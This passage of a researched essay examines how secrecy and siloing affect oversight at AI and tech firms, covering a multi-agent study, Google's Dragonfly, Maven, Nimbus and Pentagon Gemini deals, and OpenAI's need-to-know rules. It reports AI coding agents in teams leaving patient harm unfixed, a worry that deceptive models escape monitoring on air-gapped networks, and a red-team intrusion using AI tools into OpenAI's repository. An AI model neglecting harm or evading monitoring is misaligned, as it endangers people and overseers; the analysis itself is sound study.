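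Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists have used since the 1960s for people's tendency to leave a problem to others when several people could act. An AI model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to about 17 points when the researchers controlled for testing and noticing harm, and to 4 when they also controlled for attempts to fix the problem.

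On these figures, failing to see the harm explains less of the gap than failing to act on it. This is striking because the coders shared a workspace and could have run the whole program at any time. The breakdown is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

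In the sepsis task, a group chat helped somewhat with two models but did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not close it either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems across the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also did not work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, usually helped. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the project manager gave to everyone. The specification alone helped modestly and unevenly. It did not make agents test more or notice more harm, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

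The same combination worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, but only one of the models showed a clear gap on this task to begin with. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, and the experiments used only Anthropic's models.

The experiment shows that dividing up work can make a group less safe even when nobody is hiding files or afraid of losing a job. This could also happen in human teams, but the experiment can't show how often it does. Anthropic trains its models to follow instructions closely, so a coding agent that keeps to its assigned part may be doing as it was told, whereas a human engineer might mention a worry to a colleague over lunch. Human engineers also have careers to protect, and may keep quiet about a problem that an agent would report. The failure of group chat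 among agents is therefore weak evidence against the value of conversation between people. The experiment also didn't restrict what agents could see, so it doesn't test the effect of a need-to-know rule.

The finding about safety leads is easier to test on human teams. A company with 30 product teams could choose 15 at random, give each a safety lead with the power to change other people's work, and count the faults that each of the 30 teams found before and after launch.

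## Google's Dragonfly project and its privacy review, 2017 to 2018

Most of the silos in those studies formed without anyone planning them, but Google's managers deliberately created one around Dragonfly, their censored search engine for China. Although Dragonfly was not an AI model, Google's search relies partly on AI, and AIWI, a group for AI whistleblowers, includes the project among its cases in *Jack Poulson*.

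The Dragonfly case remains the fullest public account of how a large technology firm's review process dealt with deliberate secrecy, mainly because the engineer who led the privacy review described it under his own name. Leaked documents, a second named employee and Google's testimony to Congress provide other details. But most of the reporting came from one journalist, Ryan Gallagher of the news site The Intercept, and much of it relies on anonymous staff. The news agency AFP had its own source, an anonymous employee who confirmed in *Googlers bristle at censoring search for China* (2018) that the project existed.

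### Who knew about Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, citing censorship and hacking. In 2016 a few executives, including CEO Sundar Pichai, began to discuss a return, and engineers started on a prototype in early 2017. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, the planned app would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights", and link each person's searches to a phone number. It would also depend on a Chinese partner's data centres, which would give the Chinese authorities easy access to the records.

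Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew of the plan, about 0.35% of the workforce. Counts of the people working on it are lower. According to The Intercept (2018), an engineer's internal memo identified at least 215 people who seemed to be working on Dragonfly full-time. 9to5Google reported that Pichai told Congress the project had more than 100 people at one point. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the first, since more people may know about a project than work on it.

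Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, ran Dragonfly day to day. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, said Beaumont kept the project's teams apart and discouraged them from communicating except through his staff, even on technical questions. Google normally kept projects secret before launch, but in Zunger's experience people inside even a very confidential project talked freely to one another. Three sources said managers threatened to fire people who broke the confidentiality rules, and two said leaders often avoided taking notes. Another source, in The Intercept's *Inside Google’s Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018), recalled being told to deflect questions from members of their own team.

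The secrecy may have extended to the board. Sergey Brin, a co-founder and director who had pushed for the 2010 withdrawal, told employees in August 2018 that he had not known about Dragonfly until the press exposed it. According to three sources, Beaumont had told the project's staff that Brin wanted to return to China, but they were not allowed to discuss this with Brin or other senior leaders. Two of them suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position. In August, Gallagher wrote in *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (2018) that Brin "would surely have been briefed". In December, in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (2018), he still could not establish how much the directors other than Pichai had known.

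### The privacy review

Google's legal, privacy and security teams review every new product before launch. In January 2017 Google assigned Zunger to produce Dragonfly's privacy review, which he did with the security team, in a group of six to eight people. They wanted to check whether hackers could break in, whether users would control their own data, and whether the app might lead people to reveal something about themselves by accident. Zunger recalled that Beaumont heard this list at a meeting and replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

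The Intercept found three other people on the project who corroborated Zunger's description of Beaumont as hostile to the review. All three still worked at Google and spoke anonymously. Beaumont did not respond to requests for comment.

In a report of more than a dozen pages, the reviewers concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to work as part of the country's policing and surveillance system. In China, Google would find it difficult or impossible to fight a government request for data in court, refuse to build a surveillance tool, or tell users how the authorities might use their information, all of which it could do in Europe or North America.

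Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting kept being postponed. When it took place in late June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security reviewers, so they missed it. He believed that someone had excluded them deliberately, though he offered no direct proof. By then he had accepted a job at a start-up, and he did not know what happened to the report after he left.

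The public evidence doesn't show whether Pichai read the privacy report. If he read it and went ahead anyway, he made an informed decision that his reviewers thought was wrong. If he never saw it, the secrecy around the project kept its most important risk finding from the person in charge.

In either case, the reviewers knew enough to identify the main danger. An AI inventory would have added little, because they already knew that the project existed and what it was for. They needed a way to present their findings to the company's leaders without depending on the project's own managers. If Zunger is right, those managers held the meeting without the people who had written the report.

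### The search data from 265.com

More than a year later, Google's privacy staff discovered that they had also missed an important part of the project, its use of search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008. The site let people search the web but sent their queries on to Baidu, Google's main Chinese competitor. Dragonfly's engineers obtained large sets of these queries and used them to build the censorship system. They looked at the websites Google would return for a sample of the queries, then used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether China's national internet filter blocked those sites. This gave them a list of thousands of banned websites, which Dragonfly would remove from its results.

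Google's rules tightly limited the analysis of people's searches and called for privacy staff to review it. But according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*, the privacy team learned about the 265.com data only when The Intercept published its story in August 2018. Members of the team confronted the executives in charge, and after several discussions Google told the engineers to stop using the data.

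The engineers had to switch to data from searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia. These searches differed so much from those inside China that the team could hardly use them to make the results accurate. Google also moved several groups of engineers to projects for India, Brazil and other markets. "The 265 data was integral to Dragonfly," one source said. Two sources believed that the dispute had effectively ended work on the search engine.

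Gallagher based his original account of the sampling on confidential documents, which are stronger evidence than the anonymous sources behind reports of the confrontation and its effects. A Google spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny those reports to Jordan Smith, a reporter at MeriTalk.

Dragonfly had other troubles by then. The trade war between the United States and China had delayed the approval Google needed from Beijing, and the leak had brought protests from employees, human rights groups and American politicians. In a December 2018 message obtained by The Intercept (2019), Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead the project, reminded its staff that managers had told them in July that they could not make much progress for the time being. If his account is accurate, the slowdown began before the privacy team knew about the data, and the team's objection hurt a project that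 was already struggling.

Still, the privacy team had apparently got its way by mid-December, about four months after learning of the data, whereas the 2017 report had no visible effect. Knowing about the data mattered, but the timing probably helped too. The reviewers in 2017 were arguing with executives in private, but by August 2018 senators were questioning Google, which would have made overruling the privacy team awkward.

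### Traces in the shared code

Google lets its engineers see most of the company's source code. When the first story about Dragonfly appeared on 1 August 2018, employees outside the project began searching that code. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who soon resigned in protest, described their findings in an article for The Intercept. One blacklist included "human rights" and "Nobel prize". Other code linked searches to users' phone numbers, or limited air-quality readings for China to those from an unnamed source in Beijing. Managers had hidden much of the project but had missed these parts.

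Poulson's account is some of the strongest evidence about Dragonfly, because he gave his name and was there when colleagues were sharing links to the code. Those links let employees check the leak without trusting a journalist or waiting for their managers, who told them nothing for the first weeks.

But open internal records helped people investigate Dragonfly only after a leak had revealed it. The engineer who wrote the internal memo dated some of the code to May 2017, about 15 months before the leak, and there is no public sign that anyone outside Dragonfly had noticed it. This is not very surprising, since an engineer who has never heard of a project has no reason to look for it and may not recognise its code name.

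After the first story, managers also cut off access to documents about Dragonfly and then restored it one document at a time, according to a source quoted by AFP. The memo's author, who had been asked to join Dragonfly, wrote that engineers on the project were "quick to hide all of their code". The author posted the memo on 5 September to an internal mailing list for ethical concerns, but it soon disappeared. The Intercept reported that human resources staff then emailed people who had opened or saved the memo, ordering them to delete their copies, and that the emails contained hidden trackers that recorded when recipients read them.

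The engineers can't have hidden everything, because employees outside the project were still watching some of its code the following winter. Managers had told the Dragonfly staff in December that they would get other work, but Pichai would not rule out a launch, so a group of sceptical employees checked. They counted about 500 changes to the code of Dragonfly's two apps in December and more than 400 in January and February. They also found about 100 people still assigned to the project's budget, and concluded that work was continuing.

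Other employees thought that the engineers might only be finishing what they had started. The counts fit that explanation at least as well. Since August 2017 the monthly number of changes had ranged from about 150 to 500, so the 400 changes over two months, an average of 200 a month, were towards the low end. Employees could tell from the code that somebody was working on the apps, but not what management meant to do with them. In July 2019 Google's Karan Bhatia told a Senate hearing that the company had ended the project (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*).

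Google's usual staff appraisals could have revealed more about Dragonfly. Employees normally assess one another's work, but in 2019 closed committees of managers appraised the people who had worked on the project, according to TechNode's *Google is conducting a secret “performance review” of its censored China search* (2019). A source quoted in TechRadar's *Google conducts secret reviews of Project Dragonfly* said managers had kept Dragonfly documents out of the tools that employees use for peer reviews.

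Some staff wanted a right to know what Google was building, instead of depending on leaks and searches. As many as 1,400 signed a letter in August 2018 complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work, according to Meyer (2018). They asked for an ethics review that included ordinary employees, with an ombudsperson to oversee it, and wrote that "Google employees need to know what we're building", as The Intercept (2018) reported. They also pointed out that Google's new AI principles had not stopped Dragonfly. The principles ruled out technology whose purpose violated widely accepted human rights, but Dragonfly was already well under way when Google adopted them that year, after staff protested against Project Maven, a military contract.

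Keeping code open to employees also carries a security risk, which the letter's signatories had less reason to discuss. Google withdrew from China in 2010 after an attack in which, by Poulson's account, hackers broke into its source code to reach the email of Chinese dissidents. The risk has grown with the value of what Google stores. In a January 2025 presentation, *Core RiGoR Review*, Google's head of security engineering rated insiders' access to the company's intellectual property, including AI models, a "Very High Risk" (Adkins, 2025).

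Employees outside Dragonfly could read parts of its code, but their managers refused to tell them what the project was. Google could have used a short official entry to tell employees that the project existed and what it was for, while limiting the technical details to the people who needed them.

### Google's reply

Google responded to the account of the privacy review on 29 November 2018, the day the account appeared. In a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google spokesperson's statement re concerns over Project Dragonfly* (2018), a spokesperson called Dragonfly "exploratory". The spokesperson said that many privacy and security engineers had been consulted, that no product could launch without a full, final privacy review, and that Dragonfly had never reached that stage.

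Two named executives also contradicted Zunger. Heather Adkins, then a director of security and privacy, wrote that her own work on Dragonfly had been positive and that she "saw no sidelining whatsoever", according to MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. Sengupta, too, denied that anyone had sidelined the privacy and security teams. Both had reason to defend their employer, and Sengupta had helped lead the project. Zunger opposed Dragonfly as it then stood, but he gave specific details, three colleagues supported him, and Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions before publication. Adkins may also have been describing other meetings, or the period after Zunger left in 2017.

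Google was right on some points. Zunger's account confirms that the company consulted privacy engineers. Google never launched Dragonfly, so nobody can show that it would have skipped the final review. Zunger also thought there was still time to fix the problems he had found.

The word "exploratory" is harder to accept for the summer of 2018. According to a leaked transcript, Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, told the project's staff in July that he hoped to launch between January and April 2019, though the decision was not final because Google still lacked Beijing's approval. In December, Pichai told Congress that Google "currently" had no plans to launch, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the transcript contradicted him. The project had lost many of its people in the five months between the two statements, which weakens the contradiction.

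Asked about Dragonfly at a Senate hearing that autumn, Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, said he was "not clear on the contours" of the project. Poulson thought he was dodging the question. If Enright meant it literally, the executive responsible for privacy still lacked a clear view of Dragonfly weeks after the whole company had learned of it.

The statement also did not cover the 265.com data, which was the subject of a separate story in December. Under Google's rules, privacy staff should have reviewed the use of those searches during development. A final review before launch would have come after the engineers had used them.

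## Google staff and military AI, from Project Maven to 2026

In spring 2018, staff protests pushed Google to give up a Pentagon contract. The protesters had no formal say over the contract, but they had found out about it. When employees asked that August to know what Google was building, they had just seen that staff could influence a project if they knew about it.

### How staff found Project Maven

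Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google joined under an agreement it signed secretly, according to The Intercept (2018). Then somebody shared information about the project on an internal mailing list, and employees discussed it widely. About a week later, on 6 March 2018, the news site Gizmodo published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018).

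About 4,000 employees signed a petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The petition asked Pichai to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a clear policy on such work, as Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Google let the contract expire in March 2019. It also adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

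The petitioners could object without technical detail because they knew that the project existed and what it was for. It also helped that a colleague had told them on a mailing list, which reaches people who would never have searched the code. Nobody outside Dragonfly seems to have searched the code before the leak.

The protest changed what Google did, but the victory was modest. Maven was worth only a few million dollars to Google, and the Pentagon still got its software from another contractor, Palantir, which took over the work.

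### New rules on what staff could read

Google then narrowed what its employees could see. Fortune's *Inside Google's Civil War* reports that by 2019 they were clashing with management over claims that it made controversial business decisions in secret. That year Google warned staff that it could fire them for opening need-to-know documents that their work did not require. In November it fired four employees, some of whom had campaigned against its dealings with the US border agency. Google said they had searched for, opened and distributed business information outside the scope of their jobs. The four replied that Google had always encouraged people to read about other teams' projects, and that under the new rule a document could be off limits without being labelled. They believed Google was punishing them for organising.

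In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, issued a complaint against Google. It accused the company of illegally monitoring and questioning employees, and of illegally firing one of the four and an engineer who had written a browser notice about labour rights. Google said both had seriously violated its policies. The dispute ended in settlements, so no judge decided whose account was right.

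Google had a legitimate interest in stopping people from collecting and passing on its documents. But a rule against opening them puts the risk on employees, who may not know a document is off limits until they have opened it. Locking the sensitive files would have protected them better and made clear which ones were off limits. Employees who fear dismissal will probably stop reading about other teams' work altogether, even work that nobody meant to hide.

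A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff could still talk in other channels. In February 2026 Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, used a discussion channel there to criticise a possible Pentagon deal, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls using the hearts as a list of people to approach privately about a petition, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels.

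### What Google knew about Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Google said the work was for ministries such as finance, healthcare, transportation and education, and was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Employees interviewed for *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* complained that the company would not tell them what else the contract involved.

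Management knew much more. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report that Google prepared before it won the Nimbus contract. The company expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software, and could not restrict what information the Israeli government, including its defence ministry and security agency, moved onto the service. A consultancy Google hired to vet the deal recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military.

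The files also mention a separate contract for classified work, so Google's statement about classified workloads may have been accurate for Nimbus. But an employee who read the list of civilian ministries would not have guessed that the defence ministry was also a customer. Google had also said repeatedly that its general terms of service governed the deal, but The Intercept (2024) reported that contract documents and an internal email showed otherwise.

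Staff learned of the Maven contract early enough to stop its renewal. Nimbus was much harder to stop because Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years and Google had little ability to withdraw, according to a second internal report. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against Nimbus, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*.

### The classified Gemini deal

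Meanwhile, Google was rebuilding its business with the Pentagon. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion cloud contract. By March 2026 it was supplying agents based on Gemini, its main AI model, for unclassified work across the Pentagon's workforce of three million.

In February 2025, Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI. He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner reasonably finds impossible to reconcile with the deletion. The change also made it harder for staff to object. Under the old principles, an employee who knew a project's purpose could compare it with a published prohibition. Google's test is now apparently whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, and an employee would have to know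 how managers had weighed them to dispute their conclusion.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google's staff learned of their own company's negotiations largely from the press. A staff letter to Pichai on 27 April cited reports by the technology news site The Information, according to Quartz (2026). The letter initially had more than 580 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents. They asked him to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

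Google and the Pentagon signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Senior managers had assured Turner throughout March that Google would not accept such terms. He learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on Signal, and says Google never announced it internally. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues were still unaware of the deal, and that a management memo defending military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge it. By then, a Google spokesperson had confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had amended its Pentagon contract, so employees could learn more from the business news than from Google itself.

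Staff eventually learned only some of the terms. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, under the contract the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without proper human supervision. But "should not" is advisory, and the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported that Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Pichai and the heads of other suppliers that nobody could assess the safeguards without the full contracts, which neither the companies nor the Pentagon had released (Warren, 2026).

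### Why classified use narrows Google's own view

When a business uses Gemini over the internet, its requests pass through Google's servers, and Google can scan them for misuse. A classified network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet or to Google's systems. Google cannot see the prompts military staff enter there, the model's outputs, or how staff use them.

Managers reassured employees that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that its software would send requests to the model and receive replies. Turner thinks this was misleading, because people normally picture such requests going to the supplier. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own data centre and that the requests never leave it. He offers no inside knowledge, but an arrangement like this is hard to avoid, since a commander could hardly send mission details to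 a commercial data centre.

Google therefore has full technical detail about the model but may know almost nothing about its purpose in a particular operation. The technicians at Los Alamos did not know what their numbers were for because their superiors withheld it. Google's executives may not know either, and Pichai cannot tell his staff how the Pentagon uses Gemini unless the Pentagon tells him.

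Google could give some employees security clearances, but they might be unable to share what they learned with the company's reviewers, managers and directors. Nimbus has a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees who receive information from the government that they may not pass on to Google. Warren asked the American suppliers what their cleared staff can see, and whether safety researchers are consulted before a use or informed only afterwards.

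Isolation also removes a safety check on the model. Developers look for signs of deception in a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Turner argues that nobody trained to do this will read the traces on a classified network unless the military develops its own expertise. He worries that a model trying to deceive its users would face the weakest supervision in a place where it could do great damage, though he is not asking for Google's engineers to read military secrets.

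A safety review before signing can only partly make up for this, because the reviewers have to judge a purpose as broad as "any lawful government purpose". Google's reviewers have done better with specific projects. In February 2026, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg obtained. It told the government that it lacked resources. The company's own checks seem to have worked in this case, but secrecy kept employees from learning the real reason until Bloomberg published its story, the day after Google signed the classified deal.

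### Union demands and limits on speech

In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's voting members at DeepMind backed a bid for union recognition. The union wanted to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI (Fortune, 2026). Because the percentage covers only union members, it is weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff as a whole thought. Management agreed to talks later that month, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

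Turner's last day at Google was 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android phone software, also resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday. In October she told Biddle that she had begun to question her role as she learned about Nimbus (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

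Many DeepMind employees in London also had to sign non-disparagement agreements to be hired, which barred them from publicly criticising the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, according to a Washington Post report of 3 November relayed in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). One told the Post that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Staff with older contracts want theirs changed too.

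The clause restricts speech to outsiders, but it can also affect what colleagues know. Staff outside Dragonfly learned of the project from journalists, and many of those who opposed the classified Gemini deal learned of that deal the same way. If people who know about a contract are afraid to talk to the press, other employees may lose their main source of information about their own company.

### Whether staff should be a check

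Maven is the best evidence for telling employees about sensitive projects. Managers had agreed to the work in secret, and Google wrote a policy on military AI only after staff objected. The drone contest complicates this argument, since an internal review apparently stopped that project without public protest. But reviewers answer to management, and employees who know about a project can raise questions that management would rather avoid.

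The main objection is that employees answer to nobody for the result. The 4,000 who signed the Maven petition were less than 5% of Google's staff at the time. No one had chosen them to decide what software the American military should have, and the rest of the staff might have disagreed. A 2019 Wired article, quoted by PJ Media, described Google as "seemingly powerless against groups of employees" who exploited its concern for its image. The Pentagon has argued that commercial companies should not dictate how it uses their products in wartime, and it would presumably object even more to their engineers doing so. In March 2026 some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they feared it might back out again, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

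This is a good argument against giving staff a veto, but a weaker one against telling them what the company has agreed to. A petition leaves the decision with the chief executive, and in 2026 Pichai went ahead. Employees also need to know who is using a system to decide whether to keep working on it.

Leaks are a more practical problem. News of Maven reached the press about a week after it reached the mailing list, and a company that expects such leaks will understandably tell fewer people. But Google's talks with the Pentagon also leaked in 2026, although the company had told its staff almost nothing. That leak may have come from the Pentagon, in which case secrecy inside Google would not have prevented it.

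Information alone also gave employees little power. In 2026 they knew about the talks weeks before the signing, and their letter eventually drew around a thousand signatures, yet Google made no binding concession that anyone has identified. Layoffs had made protest riskier, and far more money was at stake than in 2018. The government had also just shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused.

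Turner's alternative would have given staff some information without showing them the contracts. His 25-page plan proposed a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, that would advise Pichai and the chief scientist privately. It could delay a deal by no more than ten days. If management overrode it, a yearly report to all AI employees would record that fact. Staff would not learn military secrets, but they would know that the company had gone against its own reviewers. In the case of the Dragonfly privacy report, only a small circle knew this for more than a year.

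Hassabis passed the plan to two senior policy staff. Turner says their junior colleagues liked it, but the senior two never gave him an assessment, and Google signed the Pentagon deal a few weeks later. The plan relies heavily on a chief scientist willing to appoint independent people. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the contract terms he wanted, so Google would have had to be willing to lose the deal.

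## OpenAI's need-to-know rules and the security case for them

Google's managers kept Dragonfly and the classified Gemini deal from employees who were likely to object. OpenAI has restricted what its staff can see because rivals and foreign governments want to steal its work, a reason many of those Google employees would accept.

### Information tenting

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which only employees whom the company has "read in" to a sensitive project may learn about it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a system that walled off code, data and even conversations between teams.

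The best-known project under OpenAI's need-to-know rules was o1, a model released in 2024 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its internal code name was Strawberry. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only cleared employees could discuss it in shared parts of the office, so they had to know whether the people around them were cleared too. OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Other internal systems could reach outside networks only with explicit approval.

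Under the original rules, "you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, and teams found it harder to work together. The same person said OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to the specific things they needed. The all-or-nothing rules were arguably bad for security too, because a reviewer who needed one test result had to learn all of the project's secrets to get it.

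These details come from unnamed people. OpenAI told the newspaper it was investing heavily in security and was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

### Weights and ideas

The most obvious target for a thief is a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, identifies about 38 distinct ways to attack a company that holds weights. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of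 people who can access them. Most employees would lose little from these restrictions, since they can send requests to a model without being able to copy it.

Weights also make large files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the servers that hold it can send out only 10 megabits per second, copying it takes

(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^7 = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days.

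That gives a security team time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard for its most capable models.

Ideas are much easier to carry away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies were failing to protect their "algorithmic secrets", the methods that let them train a better model with the same computing power. A researcher could pass on many of these in a short conversation, and Aschenbrenner thought they could be worth as much to a rival as a far larger computing cluster. He argued that companies can keep such secrets because trading firms already protect ideas that are just as easy to repeat.

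Limiting the number of people who know an idea can help a great deal. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If only 50 people know it, the chance is about 5%. Real employees don't all pose the same risk, and a rival would choose whom to approach, but a smaller group gives the rival fewer people to choose from.

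### Insiders and stolen accounts

The danger from insiders is real. McKay mentions Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

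If the allegations are true, a tent around each model would have given only partial protection. The documents concerned executives' travel, which a model's tent would not cover, and a recorder in a conference room picks up whatever people discuss there, regardless of who is cleared to hear it.

An outsider can also gain an employee's access by taking over their account. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its main internal code repository in less than 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they found a way into employees' ChatGPT accounts, then used one employee's AI coding tool to reach the repository. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the code. A thief could have kept going, so giving every engineer wide access is risky even if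 every engineer is loyal.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that most of its code was in one repository, and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report of a locked-down company. Perhaps the tents covered only a few projects, and some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights.

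The size of the shared code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Google's employees needed a leak to know where to look when they investigated Dragonfly, but an intruder with a good agent may not need one. This weakens the case for the kind of openness that helped those employees.

Suspicion of insiders also has a downside. Many of Silicon Valley's engineers are of Asian descent, and City AM reports growing concern about xenophobia as companies worry about espionage. Need-to-know rules have an advantage here over closer vetting of individuals, because they can be based on a person's task and apply to everyone who does it.

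### Why tents would not stop distillation

OpenAI's restrictions began in the summer of 2024 and tightened after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival to o1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it imitates the other. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. DeepSeek had not commented when The Decoder published *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*. McKay notes that the accusation would be hard to prove, because DeepSeek had published its finished model but not its training data.

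Even if OpenAI is right about the copying, need-to-know rules would not have prevented it. Someone can distil a model using its answers, which any customer can get, without knowing how OpenAI built it. The company could look for accounts that make suspiciously large numbers of requests, or it could show customers less of a model's output. It already gave o1's users a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the full text, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

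The episode supports need-to-know rules only indirectly. DeepSeek had a competitive reasoning model about four months after OpenAI first released o1, and a rival that close could do a lot with a stolen method. But the short gap also suggests that keeping a method secret may not delay rivals for long.

### Protecting secrets without hiding projects

A company can restrict access to its model weights, its methods, or information about which projects exist and what their risk tests found. The security threats don't justify all of these restrictions, though managers may describe them all as security.

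To stop the theft of weights, a company has to control who can copy them, but it doesn't have to hide the model. OpenAI publicly describes the models it sells while keeping their weights secret, so it could also tell its own reviewers about the models it hasn't released.

The risk that methods will be stolen is a better argument for tents. A company has to limit who reads the code and who hears the technical discussions, because one overheard explanation may be enough to reveal a method. But that is usually no reason to hide the project itself, or its test results, from a safety reviewer.

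A project's existence can be valuable information. If a rival learns that OpenAI has moved its best researchers to reasoning, it has a clue about what to try next. This could justify keeping the project off a list that thousands of employees can read, but it hardly justifies hiding it from a few reviewers. The secrecy may not last long either. Reuters published the name of the reasoning project, Strawberry, in July 2024, two months before the first release of o1.

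Some risk findings also need protection. A test report containing the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus would help someone who wanted to make one. The company could restrict access to those prompts and still tell other staff that the model failed the test.

Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, is a harder case because a risk finding and a technical secret may overlap. In September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind the model and the concerns it had raised. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had been investigating why "monitorability", or how well people can tell from a model's reasoning trace what it is doing, had fallen. Other safety staff could learn about the fall without knowing how OpenAI built the model. Korbak could hardly have explained it without knowing that, and his explanation might have revealed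 something a competitor could use.

### Security promises in 2026

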